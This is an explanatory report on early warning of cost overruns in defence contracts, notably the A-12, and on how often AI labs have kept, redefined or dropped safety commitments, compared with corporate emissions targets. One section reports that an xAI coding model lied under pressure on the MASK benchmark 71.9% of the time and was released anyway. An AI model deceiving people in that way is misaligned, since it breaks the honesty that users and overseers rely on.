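On average, contracts cost at least as much as the early forecast, but many individual contracts finish below it. The forecast errors at 20% complete had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. If the errors are normally distributed, an assumption that Christensen and Rees checked and could not reject, about a third of contracts finish for less than the early forecast.

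A falling CPI explains only a small part of the shortfall. Christensen and Rees appear to have used the same 52 recent contracts as Christensen and Templin, since the two samples match in every category. The average CPI of those contracts fell only from 0.977 to 0.964, enough to make the forecast about 1% too low. Most of the remaining gap must come from budget growth, for instance because the government added work. The forecast at 20% complete leaves out anything added later, so the total cost can rise well above it even if the CPI stays the same.

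The true shortfall may be even larger. Many contractors stop reporting after 80% complete, so Christensen and Rees used the cost in the last available report as the final cost. If work remained on some of those contracts, their actual final costs were higher. This might also explain why the forecasts at 70% complete seemed unbiased.

### Contracts missing from the studies

Nearly all this evidence comes from completed or nearly completed contracts. A programme that the government cancels because its costs are out of control never produces a final CPI, so it doesn't appear in the results. The contractors also had accounting systems that met the Pentagon's criteria, so their figures may be more reliable than other companies'.

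The largest known gap in this evidence is contracts with a new baseline. When a contractor can no longer do the work within its budget, it may adopt an over-target baseline, a new plan whose total budget exceeds the one for the authorised work. This can erase the overrun recorded so far. Petter and colleagues excluded 165 of their initial 822 contracts for this reason, and Christensen and Rees excluded 33 of 207. The exclusion is understandable because a CPI that restarts mid-contract can't be compared with its earlier values, but it removes about a sixth to a fifth of contracts, probably including many of the worst.

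Leaving out rebaselined contracts could bias the results in either direction. If Petter and colleagues had kept these contracts in proportion and counted them all as unstable, the share of contracts that stayed within 0.10 of their final CPI from the 20% point would have fallen from 56% to about 45%. But some rebaselined contracts probably had a low CPI before the contractor replaced the plan, and in those cases the studies left out a correct warning from earned value.

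Petter and colleagues cite earlier research that found no way to predict which contracts will get an over-target baseline. A manager using the rule at 20% complete therefore cannot tell whether a contract belongs to the group for which the studies found a stable CPI.

### Hits and false alarms

The stability studies measure how far an index moves, so they give neither a sensitivity nor a false-alarm rate.

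Christensen and Templin's figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose a manager issues a warning whenever a contract is more than 5% over budget at 20% complete. If overruns on the 147 older contracts followed a normal distribution, about 40% of those contracts would finish more than 10% over budget. The manager would have issued warnings for about 56% of these and about 28% of the others, so slightly more than half of all warnings would be correct. Actual overruns don't fit a normal distribution well, so these percentages could easily be several points out.

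Keaton, White and Unger (2011), in *Using Earned Value Data to Detect Potential Problems in Acquisition Contracts*, tested a warning algorithm on 1,094 months of data from 31 development contracts. The algorithm flagged any month in which the CPI or the SPI, calculated for that month alone, was too far from 1. They then checked whether the contractor changed its estimate of the final cost by 5% or more in a single month, which happened 99 times.

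At its most sensitive setting, the algorithm flagged the CPI one month before 51% of the largest increases (10% or more), five months before 43% of them, and a year before 28%. But it flagged 550 months at this setting, about half the total. Tossing a coin each month would therefore have caught about as many of these increases one month ahead and more of them a year ahead, though Keaton and colleagues thought the results promising. The algorithm did somewhat better on increases of between 5% and 10%, catching 59% a month ahead.

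Keaton and colleagues also looked at the 185 months in which the algorithm flagged both indices. Thirteen of these coincided with a major change in the contractor's estimate. They describe this as a detection rate of 100%, because the algorithm had flagged all 13, but the other 86 major changes came in months when it had not flagged both indices.

| | Major change that month | No major change | Total |
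|---|---|---|---|
| Both indices flagged | 13 | 172 | 185 |
| Not both flagged | 86 | 823 | 909 |
| Total | 99 | 995 | 1,094 |

Double flags appeared in 13 of the 99 months with a major change, a sensitivity of 13%, and in 172 of the 995 ordinary months, a false-alarm rate of 17%. Because they were slightly more common in ordinary months, they were useless as a signal of trouble in the same month.

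A change in the contractor's estimate is also an imperfect measure of trouble. It may reflect new work that the government has ordered, and it can come long after the team knows about an overrun. Keaton and colleagues recognised the first problem and assumed that a large increase the algorithm had not flagged was due to added work. Under that assumption, a real overrun that the algorithm missed would not count as a failure.

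Dowling (2012), in *Using Predictive Analytics to Detect Major Problems*, built a more elaborate system that forecast the contractor's estimate four to six months ahead and raised an alarm when the forecast moved outside set limits. The four-month forecasts were within 3.1% on average, but contractors seldom change their estimates much, so predicting no change would often have come close too.

Dowling's alarms caught 70% of major changes within six months, and the design allowed alarms on no more than 30% of predictions. If alarms went off at random in 30% of months, at least one would sound in the six months before 88% of problems. Real alarms tend to come in runs, which would lower that figure, but catching 70% is still not strong evidence of skill. Better evidence is Dowling's report that a major change was more than twice as likely after one of these alarms as after one from existing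 tools. However, Dowling set the alarm limits by trying over a million combinations and keeping the one that caught the most problems, and the data held back for checking contained only nine problems.

Researchers continue to try newer methods. *Advanced Earned Value Management Using Time Series Forecasts and Regression Models* (Peters, Hodgins and Levin, 2024), presented at a workshop, builds statistical forecasts from earned value data. A recent thesis, *A Predictive Machine Learning Approach to Cost Risk Management*, applies machine learning to two decades of government audit data on major defence programmes.

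*A Feasibility Study on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Rieksts and Guerrera, 2020) gives the clearest published score for machine learning, though it did not use earned value figures. It used almost 80,000 official assessments of 125 programmes. Each assessment had a written comment and a red, yellow or green rating. Rieksts and Guerrera trained a model on half of the programmes to predict which ones had ever been cancelled or had breached the Nunn-McCurdy limits, the legal thresholds for reporting cost growth to Congress, and tested it on the other half.

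The model did little better than chance, scoring 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Of the 5,000 assessments it ranked as highest risk, 65% came from programmes that had a breach or cancellation at some point. Of the 5,000 it ranked as lowest risk, 46% did, about the same share as in the whole dataset. Even the 65% may overstate the model's value as an early warning, because the label covered a programme's whole life, so an assessment written after a breach could count as a correct prediction of it.

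## Why do defence overruns still surface late?

Overruns surface late partly because forecasts are weak and partly because managers can ignore clear warnings. The best-documented case of an ignored warning is the A-12, a stealth bomber for aircraft carriers. A Navy analyst saw signs of an overrun in July 1989, eleven months before the contractors admitted to one.

### The A-12

The Navy hired McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics in January 1988 to develop the A-12 and build eight of them for flight tests. According to the DoD Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991), the contract had a target price of $4.38 billion and a ceiling of $4.78 billion. The companies had to pay any costs above the ceiling. The first flight was due in June 1990.

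The analyst warned in a footnote to her cost summary for July 1989 that one index-based forecast was about $200 million above the ceiling. In October the Pentagon comptroller's office drafted a paper estimating an excess of $500 million and a delay of a year. The draft went no further after the Secretary of the Navy and John Betti, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, disagreed with it.

By April 1990 the contract was 37% complete. Christensen (1999), in *Value Cost Management Report to Evaluate the Contractor's Estimate at Completion*, gives the figures. The contractors had spent $1,950 million on work budgeted at $1,491 million, when they should have finished work worth $2,080 million. The CPI was therefore 0.76 and the SPI 0.72. The total budget was $4,046 million, which gives these forecasts:

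| Forecast in April 1990 | Final cost ($ billion) | Compared with the ceiling ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors' own | 4.4 | 0.4 below |
| Based on the CPI | 5.3 | 0.5 above |
| Based on the SPI | 5.5 | 0.7 above |
| Based on the CPI multiplied by the SPI | 6.6 | 1.8 above |

The contractors had already overspent by $459 million but forecast a final overrun of only $354 million. To meet that forecast, they would have had to get $1.04 of planned work from every remaining dollar, up from 76 cents so far.

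Defense Secretary Dick Cheney was reviewing four major aircraft programmes at the time. Gary Christle, who ran the Pentagon office that analysed contractors' cost data, had never seen the A-12's figures because the programme was so secret. He got access to them in late March 1990, compared them with figures for earlier aircraft at the same stage, and concluded within days that the contract would finish at least $1 billion over its ceiling.

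Wayne Abba, who worked for Christle, describes what happened next in *The A-12 Cost Overrun* (2026). Navy officials found Christle's briefing "compelling" but noted that he was new to the programme. Betti heard the estimate on 4 April and telephoned both contractors on 13 April. McDonnell Douglas told him that the cost would stay within the ceiling. General Dynamics' chief executive later told investigators that he had thought the cost might exceed the ceiling by $100 million to $300 million, which the companies could absorb.

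Betti passed the contractors' views on to Cheney but left out his own staff's estimate. Others had mentioned the estimate to Cheney at briefings, without much emphasis. On 26 April Cheney announced that the programme would continue, and on 31 May the Navy ordered six more aircraft for $1.2 billion. The next day the contractors told the Navy that the first flight would be late, that they could not absorb the overrun and that the aircraft would not meet some of its specifications.

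Even the CPI forecast had been far too low. By December the Navy's programme office expected the contract to cost $7.5 billion, about 40% more than the CPI had implied in April, and the inspector general objected that this estimate was for an aircraft that fell short of the contract's specification. The contractors' own forecast had reached only $5.4 billion when the Navy terminated the contract in January 1991, according to *Naval Aviation*, a summary by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

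### Why the warnings had so little effect

Chester Paul Beach, a Navy lawyer, led the official inquiry. According to Abba, it found that the contractors' control systems were excellent and that analysts had read the trends correctly, but that nobody in management relied on their reports. One admiral suppressed the bad figures to avoid distracting a senior official from approving the next stage. Christensen and Heise note that Beach also criticised the programme manager for treating the CPI forecast as the most the aircraft could cost. The Navy's analyst had offered that forecast as her lowest estimate.

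Investigators disagreed about whether Betti had acted appropriately. Beach's team thought he had, but the inspector general faulted him for accepting general assurances without making the Navy or the contractors find an error in Christle's analysis. Betti resigned. Abba, who was a colleague and not a neutral judge, defends him as the official who had done most to make the Pentagon take cost seriously.

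The contractors had a financial reason to keep their cost forecast below the ceiling. The government paid them 80% of their allowable costs each month, but it had to reduce these payments once the forecast exceeded the ceiling. Government auditors reported that McDonnell Douglas had prepared two higher forecasts in April and May 1990 and used neither in its payment requests. The auditors calculated that the government had overpaid the two companies by $227 million, which the Navy says it later recovered.

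The companies' accounts show how much room for judgement there was. They had agreed to share profits and losses roughly equally, yet for the quarter ending in June 1990 General Dynamics reported a loss of $450 million on the A-12 and McDonnell Douglas reported none. McDonnell Douglas was counting on claims against the government that it had not yet submitted, and on cost cuts that the inspector general considered vague and unsupported.

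### Optimism in other official forecasts

Beach suspected that other programmes had the same "abiding cultural problem". Christensen (1994), in *Cost Overrun Optimism*, tested this on the same 64 completed contracts he used to study how overruns grow. At every stage from 10% complete, contractors predicted an average final overrun smaller than the average overrun they had already run up. Government programme offices were less optimistic, but their predictions were also below the overrun to date. Both groups were in effect predicting that the remaining work would cost less than its budget, when on average it cost more.

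A 1993 RAND study cited by Christensen found that official forecasts had been systematically too low for more than 20 years. One likely reason is that programme managers have to win funding every year, and a high forecast makes that harder.

After the A-12, the Pentagon required programme managers to report a best case, a worst case and a current estimate. Once a contract was 15% complete, they also had to justify any best estimate below the CPI forecast. Christensen found in *Is the Cumulative SCI-Based EAC an Upper Bound to the Final Cost* that official forecasts on later contracts were higher on average than the index-based ones, and took this as a sign that the culture was changing. The rule may account for some of the improvement, since a manager could avoid the justification by forecasting slightly more than the CPI did.

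A forecast can also pass this test and still be much too low. Christensen checked the forecast that multiplies the CPI by the SPI, which some experts had treated as a worst case, on 120 contracts completed after the A-12's cancellation. On average, it was 18% below the final cost when the contracts were 20% complete and 8% below at the halfway point.

Abba believes the reforms worked and reports that the 115 largest defence contracts were together only 5.5% over budget in April 2000. But those contracts were then about 60% complete, so their final overruns may have been larger.

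### How a contract in trouble can look healthy

The indices gave a clear warning on the A-12, but on other contracts they can look good while an overrun builds up. The radar contract from earlier had ten packages budgeted at $10 million each. In every row below, it ends up costing $125 million, but the overrun appears at different times.

| How the overrun arises | CPI at 50% complete | CPI forecast at 50% ($ million) | CPI at 90% complete | Final CPI |
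|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every package costs $12.5 million | 0.80 | 125 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The first five cost $10 million each, the last five $15 million | 1.00 | 100 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| The team does five easy packages first at $8 million each, then five hard ones at $17 million | 1.25 | 80 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Every package costs $10 million, then final tests reveal $25 million of repairs | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

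**The baseline can be too low.** If the budget is too low for all the work, the CPI falls below 1 almost at once, as in the first row. The case in the second row is more dangerous because only the later packages have too little money. This can easily happen because contractors plan near-term work in detail and leave the rest in large blocks to divide up later. GAO's *Case Study 24* (2005) looked at eight Navy ships and found that the Navy had agreed prices and set budgets without knowing enough about the ships' design or how to build them.

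**Rebaselining.** After a year, the radar team had spent $37.5 million on work budgeted at $30 million. If the contractor now adopts a new budget of $125 million and sets the value of the finished work equal to what it cost, the CPI immediately jumps from 0.80 to 1.00. If the remaining work then costs $100 million instead of the planned $87.5 million, the final CPI is 0.91, a modest overrun. Against the original plan it would be 0.73. A new baseline may be necessary, because a plan that nobody can meet is useless for managing the work, but the old one has to stay on record to show how far the programme has slipped.

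Resetting a schedule can also hide a delay. When the A-12 missed its first flight in June 1990, the Navy set a new date of December 1991, partly to protect its right to terminate the contract. The aircraft was then no longer late if measured only against the new date.

**Level of effort.** Support work hides delay in the schedule index, and it also makes part of the overrun show up late. If $20 million of the radar's budget pays for management over 30 months and the job takes 40, the managers cost another $6.7 million. That extra cost is predictable as soon as the delay is, but it does not affect the CPI until month 31, when the managers are still being paid but have no planned value left to earn.

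A team that does the easy tasks first can push both indices above 1. The contract in the third row of the table will overrun by $25 million, but a forecast based on the CPI at the halfway point shows a saving of $20 million. Christensen advises checking the SPI against the critical path, the chain of dependent tasks that determines the earliest possible finish.

**Rework.** A closed package keeps its earned value even if a later test shows that the part does not work. The repair adds cost but no earned value, unless the contractor withdraws the earlier credit. This can produce an overrun at the end, as in the last row.

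The A-12's forecasts depended heavily on how much rework flight tests would uncover. The Pentagon's independent cost group estimated the final development cost by dividing the expected cost up to the first flight by the share of development that would be complete at that point. For a first flight in December 1992, its figures imply about $6.3 billion of spending by then, including the government's own costs:

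- if 60% of development was complete, the total would be 6.3 / 0.6, or about $10.6 billion;
- if only 40% was complete, it would be 6.3 / 0.4, or about $15.9 billion.

The cost group admitted that it had no technical insight into how much redesign the tests would require. The Navy called the $10.6 billion estimate too pessimistic because it implied that the contractors' efficiency would fall from an average of 0.71 so far to 0.31 on the remaining work. The Navy's own $7.5 billion estimate already assumed a fall to 0.44. The Navy cancelled the aircraft before it flew, so neither estimate was tested.

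**Reports can be late or unreliable.** On the eight ships, GAO found that incomplete and late reports delayed the discovery of problems and the Navy's response. The indices in a late report may be correct for the date they describe but misleading about the present. The A-12's contractors reported to the Navy every month, but the programme manager forwarded the reports to the Defense Secretary's office only once a quarter, and secrecy rules then kept them from Christle's analysts.

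### Signs that come before earned value

An outsider can look for some signs of trouble, such as immature technology, before a contractor has earned any value. The Pentagon grades technologies on a nine-level scale, from a basic principle to a system proven in use, and GAO generally wants a prototype to have worked in realistic conditions (level 7) before development begins. GAO reported in 2006 that development costs had grown by about 35% on average in programmes that started with immature technology, and by about 5% in those that started with mature technology. The difference does not prove that immature technology caused the extra growth, because ambitious programmes may tend to overrun for other reasons as well, but immature technology can still be a useful warning.

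An unfinished design is another sign, because nobody can reliably budget for parts that engineers have not yet designed. The A-12's contractors ran into serious technical problems during a design review in August 1989 and had not resolved them when the review ended in December. The inspector general thought August was the logical time for the government and the contractors to start correcting the programme. That was nearly ten months before the contractors admitted the overrun, but a month after the Navy analyst's footnote, so the design review gave no earlier warning than the cost data.

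Changing requirements can make a budget obsolete even if the contractor performs well. A reviewer can spot poor schedule logic before work starts by checking whether each task is linked to the tasks it depends on. A 2010 guide from MIT and INCOSE, a professional society for systems engineers, proposes 18 leading indicators of this general kind, including trends in requirements, design approvals and technology maturity.

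### Growth that earned value cannot see

Earned value covers only the work in a contract's baseline, which may be a small part of a programme. The Navy estimated that the A-12 production aircraft would cost $60.8 billion, and the Pentagon's cost group estimated $73.8 billion. The $13 billion difference was more than either organisation's main estimate for the entire development contract. Earned value reports could not have shown which estimate was right, because almost none of those aircraft were under contract.

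The Nunn-McCurdy Act sets legal limits on growth in a major programme's cost per unit. A rise of at least 25% above the current baseline, or 50% above the original one, is a critical breach, after which the Pentagon has to end the programme or certify that it is essential and restructure it. The Act includes the original baseline because a programme could otherwise avoid a breach by resetting its current baseline.

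Some of these cases begin inside a contract, where earned value could detect them. Anderson and Diehl studied the Navy's Advanced Arresting Gear, which stops aircraft as they land on a carrier, and traced its Nunn-McCurdy review to excessive cost growth in the development contract.

In January 2024, the Air Force reported a critical cost breach on Sentinel, its replacement for the Minuteman III nuclear missiles. In July, the Pentagon estimated the programme's cost at $140.9 billion, 81% more than the 2020 estimate. The Pentagon certified Sentinel as essential but withdrew the approval that had let the programme enter full development, and ordered the Air Force to restructure it.

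Most of the increase came from the launch sites and command centres and the work of converting them for the new missile. Earned value could show whether the development contractor was overspending on its current tasks, but most of the construction was years away, so a CPI of 1.00 on the development contract would have been no evidence that the Air Force could afford the silos.

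## How often have AI labs kept their safety commitments?

Nobody keeps an archive of AI labs' safety commitments comparable to the Pentagon's contract data, so any estimate of how often labs miss their commitments has to come from a few partial counts.

### The White House commitments

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, covering subjects such as red-teaming, watermarking and the security of model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators of what the companies had done. The commitment on weight security has three indicators: cybersecurity practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats,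 and limits on which staff have access.

Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off, while the others had signed at least fifteen months before it.

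Weight security had the lowest average score of the eight commitments, at 17%. That average includes a zero for the software company Palantir, but a table in the same paper shows Palantir with full marks, which would raise the average to 23%.

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public document good enough to show that the company had done what the indicator describes. The company may still have kept its word. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company with excellent security has good reasons not to describe it in detail. Wang and colleagues also ignored leaks and press reports, so that each company controlled its own score. This is one reason OpenAI could come first despite reports that it had not delivered the computing power it promised to alignment research. That promise was also separate from the eight commitments.

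A positive score is also weak evidence that a company kept its commitment. Half of the companies got full marks for watermarking even though they made no models that produce sound or images. Without those scores, the overall average falls to 50%. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Some indicators, such as "advance AI safety research", are too vague to count as commitments under the definition used here.

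So the true miss rate could be higher or lower than the 47% of scores that were zero. Evidence was missing for 18 of the 90 scores (20%) for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google combined. xAI did not sign.

### The Seoul deadline

The commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul are easier to check because they had a deadline and required a public document. Sixteen companies, not all the same ones, agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. According to *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, each framework had to state what level of risk the company would consider intolerable and how it would keep risk below that level. The companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level.

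The Midas Project (2025) graded all sixteen companies just after the deadline. Ten had not fully met the commitment, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, and six companies got an F. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had published frameworks by then, but The Midas Project thought all the risk thresholds were vague, and its highest grade was Anthropic's B-. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, states that six companies met the commitments, four partly met them and six fell short. It takes these numbers from The Midas Project's tracker, so it does not confirm them independently.

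METR's list of published frameworks offers a separate check. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, it included ten of the original sixteen signatories. The six missing were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

Ten of the 16 companies (63%) therefore failed to deliver everything on time, and six (38%) still had not published a framework ten months later. Both percentages are rough because they cover so few companies. The 95% confidence interval for the 63% runs from about 35% to 85%.

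### xAI's honesty threshold

xAI met the Seoul deadline only with a draft. In it, xAI (2025) left the limits blank. The threshold for a test of practical virology skills, for example, appeared as "X% (e.g. 15%)".

The August version included specific numbers, such as the 50% limit on dishonesty on the MASK benchmark. MASK measures how often a model under pressure to lie contradicts the answer it gives consistently when questioned neutrally. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated six days after the August version, reports a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a new coding model, which the company released anyway.

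xAI explained in the model card why it was not worried. The high rate might be partly a side effect of safety training, which had taught the model to answer every question that was not clearly malicious. And because the model was meant for coding, and xAI did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant, the results did "not currently pose serious concerns".

Critics replied that the threshold had no exception for coding models. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* pointed out that it applied to every deployment. Gallagher adds that loss of control is arguably a greater danger with a model that carries out tasks on its own than with one that only chats. xAI's own model card also weakens its case, since it notes that people can use the model for general chat. The company may have been right that this release was harmless, because MASK measures little that bears on catastrophe.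 But it could have written an exception for coding models into the framework in August, and it made one only when a model failed the test.

According to Gallagher, a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, was just under the limit, at 49%. In December, xAI (2025) restated the limit, again without an exception. In June 2026, xAI (2026) published a framework whose section on accepting risk contains no number. The decision to release now reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", which no outsider can check against a test score.

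### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023, was the model for most later safety frameworks. Anthropic called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if the measures were not ready. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment.

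According to GovAI, the promise had always included an escape clause. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy widened the clause to let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. GovAI nevertheless thinks Anthropic gave people the impression that the promise was binding and did not correct that impression.

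The old policy would have required protection against theft of the weights by hostile states at the next level. Version 3.0 also made this a recommendation for the whole industry instead. Anthropic dropped its promise that, once a model could do the work of a junior researcher, it would make a written case that it had reduced the risks. In return, it began publishing its roadmap of safety goals and promised a report on overall risk every three to six months. These reports also cover models used only inside the company if they pose significant extra risk.

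Anthropic mainly argues that it cannot make AI safe alone. It says that if it stopped while others continued, less careful companies would take the lead and it could no longer do useful safety research. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company could not bind itself while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to invent such policies and led the work on version 3.0, bases much of his defence on how the old promise affected people inside Anthropic. If the company concluded that a model had crossed the next threshold, it might have had to stop for years. This created "an enormous amount of pressure", in words Gallagher quotes, to declare that the models lacked the dangerous capabilities. Karnofsky felt that pressure, though he does not believe it led Anthropic to make any unreasonable judgements.

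He also argues that the old policy set goals by asking what would make the risk low, without asking whether anyone could achieve them. Making models resist attempts to extract weapons advice was hard but possible, and making it a public goal got many teams to work on it together. Defending the weights against state-backed thieves was not possible in the time available without a pause, so people had no realistic target. He does not think a pause by one company would persuade anybody, because he expects a long period in which a lab can show neither that its models are safe nor that they are dangerous. A lab that paused during this period would look alarmist.

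Karnofsky is defending his own work, but his account of the pressure is more credible because it reflects badly on Anthropic. The pressure also makes kept commitments harder to count. A conditional commitment applies only once its condition is met, and here the company that would have to act on it decides whether that has happened. If the pressure made Anthropic even slightly slower to recognise a dangerous capability, its record would look better than it should. A defence manager who estimates the progress of his own work package has a similar conflict of interest.

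Gallagher sees the episode as proof that companies should not write and enforce their own rules, because competition will push those rules towards the weakest. She cites the researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that labs would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. GovAI's reviewers were also unhappy at first, and they still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. But they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they would rather it admitted this than left in place a promise it would not honour.

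The commitment counts as dropped, whichever side is right about safety. Anthropic dropped it before it was due, so we can't know whether the company would have kept it.

### Grades from an outside panel

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached dangerous thresholds. These four are half of the eight companies that METR listed in December 2025 as having conditions for halting development.

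The index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to governance, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts read the evidence and grade each company from A to F in each area, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averages the grades.

| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Answered the institute's survey |
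|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Perhaps companies that take safety seriously are also more willing to answer questions, or perhaps their answers gave the panel more to credit them for. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers can't tell how closely the experts agreed, though they can for the White House study.

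Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their model weights, because those companies' customers add their own safety controls.

The bigger difficulty in estimating a base rate from these grades is that they measure how good a company's practices are, not whether it kept its commitments. A company that promised very little would fail even if it kept every promise, and the top grade could go to a company that kept most, but not all, of a long list of promises.

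### What the law can enforce

The White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and Anthropic's promise to pause were all voluntary, but California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The law concerns catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

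New York's RAISE Act also requires companies to publish a framework and follow it, according to Gallagher. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI places similar obligations on companies that sign it. One clause, quoted by METR, requires signatories to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

xAI released its coding model before the California law existed. Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, reported the breach in the week the governor signed the bill. xAI then kept the MASK threshold in its December framework, which it wrote to comply with the new law, so a similar release in early 2026 might have been illegal. The June framework contains no such number for a release to exceed.

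The main weakness of these laws is that they make companies follow their own frameworks but let them decide most of the content and rewrite it. The penalties are also small. Gallagher puts the maximum under the California law at $1 million per violation and Anthropic's revenue at nearly $20 billion a year, which is more than $1 million every half hour.

Anthropic also chose which of its promises would be enforceable. Just before the law took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties and left the RSP as a voluntary policy. Gallagher objects that the compliance framework defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Only vague promises are therefore enforceable, not the detailed ones in the RSP. She argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the compliance framework, because the company designed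 it to be easy to comply with.

Having two documents has some merit. A company that risks a fine for missing its published goals has a reason to publish easy ones, so the separation may be why Anthropic still publishes hard ones. Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Gallagher cites for the opposing view, defends the law's lack of detail because the technology is changing too fast for legislators to know what the right standards are. But Anthropic can still change or miss its more ambitious goals without legal penalty, so neither argument helps an outsider who wants to hold it to them.

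### Which kind of miss is commonest

The table sorts the known misses at the leading labs, counting each commitment once.

| Kind of miss | Cases |
|---|---|
| Late | xAI's full safety framework; the first phase of Anthropic's security prototype |
| Partial | Anthropic's work under extreme security, which did not focus on the physical controls; OpenAI's computing power for alignment research |
| Redefined | Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard; xAI's honesty threshold; the pause pledges of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta; OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex (disputed); Google's tests of an updated Gemini model (disputed) |
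| Dropped | Anthropic's promise to pause; Anthropic's routine checks of its training data |

Redefinition is the most common kind, with seven of the thirteen cases, or five of eleven without the disputed ones. Some of the classifications are debatable. xAI's threshold could move to the last row now that its number is gone, though redefinition would still be at least as common as any other kind. The index also does not make clear whether each of the three weakened pause pledges still has any force.

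Across the wider industry, if the six Seoul signatories missing from METR's list have given up on publishing a framework, that adds six dropped commitments and makes dropping a commitment slightly more common than redefining one.

The list is also biased towards misses that leave a public trace. A watchdog can compare two versions of a framework and find the changed sentence, but late or incomplete internal work usually goes unnoticed unless the lab reports it. Anthropic appears so often partly because it publishes more about its own progress than the other labs do.

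### Emissions targets as a larger sample

Companies have set voluntary climate targets for longer than AI labs have set safety targets, and far more of the climate targets have come due. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 firms that had promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. The targets had run for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a firm's direct emissions or of the emissions from the energy it bought.

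By the firms' own reports, 633 (61%) achieved their targets and 88 (8%) failed. The other 320 (31%) stopped mentioning the target without ever disclosing the outcome. Finnair was one of these, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability*. It dropped its 2020 target from its financial statements and replaced it with two new ones, for 2025 and 2045.

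Some firms that went quiet had replaced an old target with a more ambitious one, so not all of them were hiding a failure. Jiang and colleagues could calculate the outcome for those whose targets were for total emissions, and found that 63% would have missed. The miss rate depends heavily on what one does with the silent firms:

| Treatment of the 320 targets that disappeared | Misses | Miss rate |
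|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 88 of 721 | 12% |
| Assume that 63% of them failed | About 290 of 1,041 | 28% |
| Count them all as dropped | 408 of 1,041 | 39% |

The last row uses the same definition of a miss as the one used for AI labs. Counting only targets with a reported outcome would suggest that firms missed about one in eight.

Firms that stopped reporting on their targets usually did so before 2020, and only 15% stopped in 2020 itself. In earlier years, these firms had been behind a straight-line path to their target more often than the firms that succeeded. Comparing progress with a straight line is a simple version of comparing earned value with planned value, so this is some evidence that the method can give warning of dropped commitments outside defence.

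The press covered only three of the 88 failures, all at firms that had admitted missing their targets in their sustainability reports. Jiang and colleagues found no significant effect of the failures on share prices, environmental ratings or the tone of media coverage, although announcing the targets had improved both the ratings and the tone.

Legal pressure was not associated with better results either. In countries that required firms to disclose environmental information, 57% of firms achieved their targets, compared with 71% elsewhere, and 34% of targets disappeared, compared with 22% elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues suggest that firms under more scrutiny may find it better to drop a target than to miss it, or that firms under less scrutiny may overstate their success. If the first explanation is right, laws that bind AI labs to their published frameworks could also lead them to remove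 demanding commitments.

Emissions targets are mostly numerical and firms report on them every year, so AI labs' vaguer commitments should be at least as easy to drop quietly. A miss rate of 40% is a reasonable starting point for AI labs, though judging by the Seoul deadline, the rate could be above 60% on a strict count. At 40%, someone who predicted that labs would keep every commitment would be right 60% of the time. An indicator that caught 80% of misses and gave false alarms on 30% of kept commitments would be right 74% of the time.

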